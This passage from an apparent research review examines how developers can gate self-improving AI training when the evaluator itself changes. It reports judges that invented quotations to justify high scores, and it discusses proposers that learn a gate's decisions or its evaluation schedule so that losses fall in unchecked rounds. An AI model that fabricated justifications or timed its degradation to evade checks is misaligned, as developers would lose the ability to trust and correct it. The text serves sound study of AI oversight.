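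The full set is weaker evidence than the four outside benchmarks, because it uses the same 100 prompts and its labels came from a panel of language models. Liu and colleagues also found that, late in training, some checkers gave scores of 3 or 4 to mediocre evaluations, invented quotations to justify high scores, or reasoned for so long that they ran out of space before giving a score.

The decline was much milder in the other two models. For the small Gemma 4 model, V and accuracy on the difficult criteria both selected step 160, so including the checker's error did not change the choice. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for only 75 steps and did better on RubricBench at the end than at its chosen checkpoint. The evidence that V selects better checkpoints than accuracy alone therefore comes from one run.

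### Did the checker have to move?

Liu and colleagues repeated the main run with other sources of reward. Each cell gives the result at the selected checkpoint and then at the end of training:

| | Synchronised checker | Frozen copy of the original model | Frozen external model, 27B | Agreement among the judge's own evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult criteria | 73.7% / 75.9% | 62.7% / 61.3% | 73.1% / 72.4% | 65.3% / 56.5% |
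| HealthBench | 85.9% / 82.9% | 85.0% / 76.0% | 79.8% / 79.7% | 82.5% / 83.5% |
| RubricBench | 79.1% / 77.8% | 76.5% / 77.8% | 79.9% / 79.4% | 73.1% / 73.0% |
| Correlation on summaries | 0.441 / 0.345 | 0.442 / 0.454 | 0.471 / 0.459 | 0.447 / 0.435 |

With the frozen copy, the judge improved only from 60.8% to 62.7% on the difficult criteria, which is good evidence that a weak checker benefits from being updated. By the end of training, rewarding agreement had made the judge worse than the original model on both the difficult criteria and RubricBench.

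Liu and colleagues say that the external model performs worse than the synchronised checker across the set of benchmarks, but it did better on RubricBench and on summaries. Its clear failure was on HealthBench, where accuracy fell below the original 82.5%. But its results were much more stable, and none fell by more than 1.2 points (or 0.012 in correlation) between the selected checkpoint and the end of training. A developer who cannot afford human labels to decide when to stop training might reasonably prefer the external model.

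### How far the monitor can be trusted

The formula for V measures the size of the checker's errors and not its ability to rank evaluations. Suppose a checker gave full marks to everything. Its error e would equal the judge's average error rate per prompt, which was 22.4% at step 130. V would then be

(0.737 + 2 × 0.776) / 3 = 0.763

This is higher than the real checker's 0.742, even though a checker that gives every evaluation the same score provides nothing to learn from. By step 200, V for this useless checker would have risen to 0.79. This is consistent with the derivation because 2e is only an upper limit on the error in a difference. A checker that always scores exactly one point too high has an e of 0.25 but makes no error in any difference.

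The paper's comparison of selection methods raises the same doubt. One alternative to V was to choose the checkpoint where the checker's scores correlated best with the correct scores, a measure that a uniform change in leniency would not affect. By that measure the checker was best at step 200, when the outside benchmarks had already declined. V picked a better checkpoint, but this may be because it reacted to a change in the checker's leniency or to unreadable scores, which count as the maximum error. A developer who uses V should also track the share of pairs that the checker ranks correctly.

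Sampling error is a separate problem. The 95% interval for V at step 130 runs from 0.685 to 0.797, which includes the value of about 0.70 at step 200. The two checkpoints may still differ despite this overlap, because both measurements use the same prompts and so share part of their error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the 0.04 fall is about 0.018, so the fall is a little more than two standard errors. A paired comparison would settle whether the checkpoints differ, but the paper gives only separate intervals.

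Choosing the highest of many estimates also favours those that are too high by chance. With a check every ten steps, the run produced 20 values of V. If all 20 checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest value would be about 0.05 too high on average. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would still be about 0.02 too high.

Liu and colleagues respond to this objection in an appendix. V is unbiased at any checkpoint fixed in advance, and they accept that this guarantee doesn't cover picking the checkpoint with the highest V. But they say they use V to find a region of good checkpoints, from step 120 to 140, and that the exact choice within it makes almost no difference. When they left out a different third of the prompts each time, the highest V came at steps 140, 130 and 130. They leave a formal stopping rule with a controlled error rate to future work.

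The reply is a reasonable defence of the checkpoint, because if nearby checkpoints perform equally well, it hardly matters which of them scored best by chance. The three repetitions are weaker support, because any two of them share half their prompts. One argument in the appendix also puts the rise in e after step 130 at about 0.15 per ten steps. This is hard to reconcile with the published errors, which imply a rise of only 0.07 over all 70 remaining steps.

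The reply also doesn't match the published algorithm, which never blocks an update. The algorithm saves a checkpoint whenever V reaches a new high, trains until the step budget runs out, and then returns the saved checkpoint with the highest V. The region from step 120 to 140 is visible only because training continued long enough for V to fall.

In a single run, this wastes only computing time, here the last 70 of 200 steps. It would be more serious if the judge were already supplying rewards for another model, because that model would have trained on the deteriorating scores.

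To use V as a gate, a developer would have to decide at step 140 without knowing how later steps turn out. The developer could compare the current checkpoint with the best one so far on the same prompts, and halt training once the paired difference shows a decline beyond a set margin. The repeated comparisons would need an error budget, and the 100 prompts would become less reliable with reuse, as any anchor set does.

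### What other designs hold fixed

RecurSE changes the weights of the judge and checker together but keeps the criteria, the checker's instructions and the verified labels fixed. Accuracy is therefore comparable between steps 130 and 200, even though the rewards are not.

Its developers then used the trained judge in a more conventional way, freezing the checkpoint from step 130 and having it choose the better responses for training a 27-billion-parameter model. That model gained 0.6 points on the science questions of GPQA and 1.6 and 2.4 points on two tests of following guidelines and procedures. When the untrained judge chose the responses, the model lost 1.9 points on GPQA and gained less than a point on each of the other tests. Training the judge first and then freezing it gives the generator a better evaluator whose scoring scale stays fixed, although this judge will also go out of date.

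ImageRSI freezes the image generator and trains the judge, changing the judge's weights only between rounds of data collection. The judge trains on another model's annotations, so its own approval of an image does not count as proof that the image is good. Han and colleagues measure the final results with a separate evaluator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and never feed its verdicts back into the generation of the same images.

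The system also fixes the list of requirements before it generates the first image, so it cannot improve a score by dropping a requirement. Removing this restriction reduced the share of images that met every requirement from 65.7% to 57.8%. That experiment involved repairing individual images, not retraining the judge, but retraining calls for the same precaution so that a candidate evaluator cannot pass its test by changing the test's requirements.

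Liu and colleagues describe two other systems from 2026, EvoLM and DynamicRubric, as training the generator alongside rubrics, or lists of criteria, that change during the run. This could help when a generator already satisfies every item on an old list. It also makes scores harder to compare, because the same answer, judged by the same model, may meet 90% of last week's criteria but only 80% of today's. For a crossed comparison, the developer would have to save each version of the rubric as well as the judge's weights.

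As a compromise, the developer can update the evaluator only at intervals, as in ImageRSI and the most successful of Sarr's simulated loops. The evaluator is frozen between updates, so the gate can use the ordinary sequential tests. At each update, the developer can recheck the evaluator on labelled answers and set a new baseline before training resumes. Longer intervals give the gate more scores that can be compared with each other, but they also give the generator more time to exploit the same weaknesses in the evaluator.

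## Whether a changing evaluator can be checked at all

A developer who rechecks each new evaluator on labelled answers trusts the labels to be correct and to cover the answers that matter. Someone could ask what justifies that trust, and then ask the same about the justification. The argument that these questions never reach a satisfactory end has four premises:

1. A gate relies on an evaluator to distinguish good updates from bad ones.
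2. The evaluator changes during training.
3. To decide whether a change improved the evaluator, the developer needs a standard.
4. The standard is either another evaluator, which raises the same question again, or something fixed, which covers only part of what matters.

If all four hold, no gate inside the loop can fully establish its own reliability.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) makes this regress precise by describing each evaluator by the inputs it cannot tell apart. Suppose the old evaluator reads only the final answer to a mathematics problem, and the new one also reads the reasoning. The old evaluator cannot tell a valid solution from a flawed one with the same answer, so its verdicts cannot show whether the new evaluator prefers the valid one.

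A third evaluator could settle the matter, but someone would then have to check the third. Mahran points out that this chain need not be infinite, because with a finite set of possible inputs, finitely many steps lead to an evaluator that separates all of them. However, every step relies on an evaluator that nobody has checked.

The first three premises are difficult to reject. A gate could do without an evaluator and measure only how far the generator has moved, but that distance does not show whether the generator got better or worse. A developer could also freeze the evaluator, which stops the regress but lets it go out of date. The serious replies address the fourth premise with standards that need no further check or that cover enough of what matters.

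### Proofs and executable tests

A proof checker is a program that compares each step of a proof with rules of logic that stay the same however good the generator becomes. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) ranks sources of evaluation by reliability, with proof checkers first, followed by tests that run code, learned judges and a model's own confidence. A loop scored by a proof checker can run indefinitely without accepting a false proof.

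The rules of Go gave AlphaZero similar protection. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes the difficult case as a loop in which the evaluator also needs to improve.

Executable tests are reliable for the cases they cover, but they leave gaps. If a sorting function is tested on five lists, a function that stores the five sorted lists will pass without being able to sort any other list.

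A reliable evaluator also doesn't guarantee a good generator. The survey describes experiments by Lin in which a model trained on pass-or-fail code tests improved, then collapsed in the same run, sometimes to a success rate near zero. A gate using those tests would at least have measured the collapse correctly.

The main weakness of this reply is its limited coverage, since no proof checker can decide whether a summary is useful or a research question is worth asking. The survey uses the term "frame lock-in" for a loop that keeps getting better at an objective that is no longer worth pursuing. A loop that proves thousands of correct theorems nobody needs would be an example. Every measurement inside the loop would look healthy because it would track progress towards the old objective. The survey acknowledges that the evidence for this failure is scattered.

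### Human labels

When a developer wants answers that people find helpful, human judgments are close to the goal, so the regress can reasonably stop there. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) built a system on this principle in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*. It improves AI agents and their evaluators together, editing the agents' code rather than their weights.

The search runs in epochs, and one evaluator stays frozen during each one. At the end of an epoch, the system tests candidate evaluators on a fixed set of items with human or objective labels, which the agents cannot see. A candidate replaces the current evaluator only if it scores higher. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because the two evaluators apply different standards and their scores should not be mixed.

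Let Q be an evaluator's exact score on the fixed set, and suppose each measured score is within η of Q. If the new evaluator has the highest measured score, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

With η = 0.03, a replacement that looks better could be up to 0.06 worse. If the developer takes fresh measurements at every replacement, such losses can add up, as in bio-creep.

Iacob and colleagues accept that a fixed benchmark may limit how good the evaluators can become. To get past this limit, they also reward new evaluators for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous evaluator had accepted. This produced a reviewer that was equally strict with human-written and AI-written papers. But the reward assumes that the accepted papers deserved rejection. No human label confirms this, so the standard applied to those papers is a design choice.

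Labels described as trusted may also come from another evaluator. In one of Wahi's test suites, people scored 15 of 54 code directories, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The reported agreement is therefore mostly with that model's labels.

Developers can stretch a small number of human labels further. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates on a small human-labelled sample and then uses them in a test on many answers that only the judge has scored. The basic correction follows from the earlier formula for the acceptance rate p. If θ is the unknown share of correct answers, then

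θ = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In Zhou's figures, the formula gives the true accuracy only when the error rates are current. Before training, it gives (0.716 − 0.651) / (0.964 − 0.651) = 0.21, which is the true accuracy. After training, p was 0.918 and the true accuracy was 0.20. The formula then gives 0.85 with the old error rates and 0.20 with error rates measured again after training.

Even with new labels, the estimate becomes more sensitive to small errors as the judge gets worse at telling right from wrong. After Zhou's training, an error of 0.01 in p would shift θ by 0.17.

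### A weaker but independent checker

A checker can be useful even if it is less capable than the evaluator it checks. In Mahran's example, a solution has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, which makes 20 possible solutions. An evaluator that reads only the answer sorts them into ten groups. A checker that reads only the reasoning is cruder and sorts them into two, but the two together separate all 20.

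Mahran proves that adding a checker helps a group of evaluators distinguish more inputs only if the new checker separates two inputs that all the others confuse. By this measure, a second copy of the judge adds nothing, although averaging the two copies' verdicts may still reduce noise. A model from another company also adds little if it confuses the same answers, as many of the models in Zhou's panel did.

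Even when a checker can tell two answers apart, it may not identify the right one. The checker also needs validation, and if it changes during training, validating it raises the same problem again. Still, each added checker with different blind spots widens the range of errors that can be caught, and the developer doesn't need a single evaluator that is better than all the others.

### Delayed outcomes

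Results from outside the loop can expose an evaluator that has stopped tracking real progress. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes an automated system that ran the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model. It compared an internal development score with the model's score on an outside leaderboard:

| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
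| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The two scores agreed in round 1. By round 3, the development score had risen by another 0.11, but the leaderboard score by only 0.03. The system then changed its strategy and reached its best leaderboard score in round 4, even though the development score fell. A gate on the development score would have kept the round 3 model. The last gain of 0.01 on the leaderboard could be chance, but the earlier divergence is much larger.

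Leaderboard scores arrive sooner than most real outcomes. If a company needs a month to learn whether an assistant solved its customers' problems, and it updates the model every week, it will have adopted about four more updates before the first result arrives and will struggle to tell which update was responsible. Once the system starts changing its strategy in response to the outside score, that score also becomes part of the loop and, like an anchor set, gradually becomes less reliable as an independent check.

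### How much assurance a developer needs

The argument rules out only full assurance, and a developer may need much less. For example, the error budget of Wu and colleagues is useful even though it covers only one declared measure and not a change of evaluator.

This is a good reply because it starts from the argument's conclusion and addresses what can still be achieved. It also requires the developer to state what the fixed standard covers, since an update can pass every check and still cause harm outside that area.

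According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, nobody has established how much outside evidence a self-improving loop needs. The survey describes the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own text for ten rounds. The amount of new information per round fell by 55%, but a single outside verification step in the third round restored it. This suggests that a little outside evidence can have a large effect. However, the study measured how much the text changed, not whether it improved, and it didn't update any model's weights.

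### A candidate that defeats any automatic gate

The regress is about where the standard comes from. Brian Moser and colleagues prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (October 2026) that even if the standard were exact, no automatic gate could recognise every real improvement for all possible programs.

Under the standard used in the proof, a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. The current program outputs 0, so it scores 0. The gate is a program that compares the current program with a candidate and always finishes with a decision to accept or reject the candidate.

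Now consider a candidate that runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the decision implies:

| The gate's decision | The candidate's behaviour | The gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Outputs 0 and scores 0 | It accepted a candidate that is no better |
| Reject | Outputs 1 and scores 1 | It rejected a real improvement |

The gate is wrong whether it accepts or rejects the candidate. The candidate needs a copy of its own code to run the gate on itself, and Kleene's recursion theorem, from the theory of computation, guarantees that such a program exists. The gate always finishes, so the candidate does too.

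Moser and colleagues describe this result as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, that no program can decide any nontrivial property of what other programs compute. They add an explicit candidate that defeats the gate. They also show that a gate cannot, in general, find just one improvement among many proposals, even if it can read the code of the program that generates them.

Common variations on the gate do not remove the limit:

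- **Random decisions:** A gate that flips coins and errs at most a third of the time could be converted into an exact one by simulating every sequence of coin flips. Since no exact gate exists, neither does the random one.
- **A hidden gate:** Hiding the code makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. A proposer can also learn to predict the gate from its past decisions.
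- **A gate with memory:** For every state the gate can be in, some candidate defeats it.

The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults people, because a person is not a program that always returns a computable decision, though people can still decide incorrectly.

The result is also a worst case. It doesn't establish how often a real gate will meet such a candidate, or that useful gates are impossible. The theorem rules out a gate that, for every possible candidate, never accepts a bad update and never misses a good one. Either guarantee is possible alone, since a gate can reject everything or accept everything.

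In ordinary training, a model with a fixed limit on answer length always stops, and it cannot run the gate while answering. The closest practical danger is an agent that can run code and has learned how the gate decides.

### Guarantees for the measured score

Most real tests set a time limit and consider a limited number of candidates. Moser and colleagues show that a simple procedure works under these conditions. The gate runs each candidate up to the time limit, compares its score with that of the current program, and returns the first candidate that scores higher. It returns a candidate only if its measured score is higher, and it always finds such a candidate if the list contains one.

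The time limit also makes the self-referring candidate fail. The gate takes longer to test all the candidates than any one of them is allowed to run, so a candidate that starts running the whole gate inside itself times out and scores 0.

These guarantees apply only to the score within the time limit. A program that gives the right answer one second too late counts as a failure, even if users would have waited.

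### A measured score that rises as performance falls

Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that all pass such a gate but make the program worse. Suppose there are six tasks. The measured score counts the tasks the program solves within the time limit, and the true score counts all the tasks it eventually solves.

The first program solves all six, but too slowly to get credit for any of them. Each update makes one task fast and causes the program to fail another:

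| | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate correctly accepts all three updates because each one raises the measured score. The example involves no attempt to deceive the gate, and the test never changes. The entire loss comes from answers that arrive after the time limit.

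An occasional evaluation with a longer time limit reveals the loss. If the limit is long enough for the slow answers to finish, the four programs score 6, 5, 4 and 3. The developer also has to test an earlier version under the longer limit, because the final program scores 3 under both limits and its scores alone would not reveal the loss. This is another reason to keep old checkpoints.

Moser and colleagues recommend a small compute budget for routine checks and a larger one for occasional checks. If the larger evaluation uses ten times as much compute as a routine one and runs every 20 rounds, it adds about 50% to the compute used for evaluation. For a language model, a larger budget could mean longer answers.

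The larger evaluation has to include what the smaller one leaves out. If a judge accepts convincing but wrong answers, giving it ten times as many answers will only measure more precisely how often it makes that mistake. In that case, the larger budget should pay for human labels or a different method of checking.

A proposer that learns the schedule could adapt to it, perhaps by confining losses to rounds between large evaluations or to tasks that exceed even the longer limit. How quickly the true score can then fall is an open question. Random timing would make large evaluations harder to predict but leave some long gaps. If each round has a 1 in 20 chance of a large evaluation, the chance of going 20 rounds without one is 36%.

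### Accepting only proved improvements

The Gödel machine avoids false approvals by requiring a proof for every change. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program whose initial code contains axioms about its hardware, its environment and the code itself, and a utility function that defines success. One part of the program works on its task while another searches for proofs. The program rewrites itself as soon as it proves that switching immediately to the new code has higher expected utility than keeping the old code.

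Keeping the old code includes the option of searching longer for something better, so the proof covers that alternative too. The proof also accounts for the effects on all later rewrites. Schmidhuber says this collapses the levels of checking into one. A new proof searcher needs no separate evaluator, because the old searcher has already proved that adopting it is worthwhile.

This ingenious answer to the regress depends on a fixed starting point. The guarantee assumes consistent axioms and takes the utility function as given. The machine may change that function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. If the original function rewards the wrong thing, the machine will evaluate every proposed correction by that same function.

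Requiring proof also makes the machine miss improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore changes whose benefits it cannot prove.

Moser and colleagues show that, under their simple standard, any gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. A computer could list every provable improvement by working through all possible proofs in turn, but it could not do the same for every true improvement, because the current program may score 0 by running forever, and no general method can confirm that a program will never stop. The provable improvements and the true ones therefore cannot be the same set.

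Schmidhuber considers Rice's theorem less important in practice because it concerns infinite sets of cases, while a real machine handles a limited number of events in its lifetime. That is a fair point about the logical limit, but a gate for a language model would also need axioms that describe what makes an answer useful, and nobody has such a description.

### Too few trusted labels

The shortage of trusted labels is a different kind of limit. More labels make a gate better at judging the updates that a real training run produces, although they won't help it recognise every improvement among all possible programs.

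Suppose a developer wants to confirm that a new evaluator agrees with people on 82% of answers, compared with 80% for the old one. The new evaluator alone is right on 6% of the answers, and the old one alone on 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at a 5% error rate, the developer needs about 1,540 labelled answers. Confirming the same improvement separately on ten topics would take about 15,400. Each later change of evaluator needs another test, and the labelled answers become less reliable as a test the more they are reused.

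These resource requirements are likely to limit a developer long before any theorem about self-referring programs does. Large faults, such as those of Zhou's judge, take far fewer resources to find.
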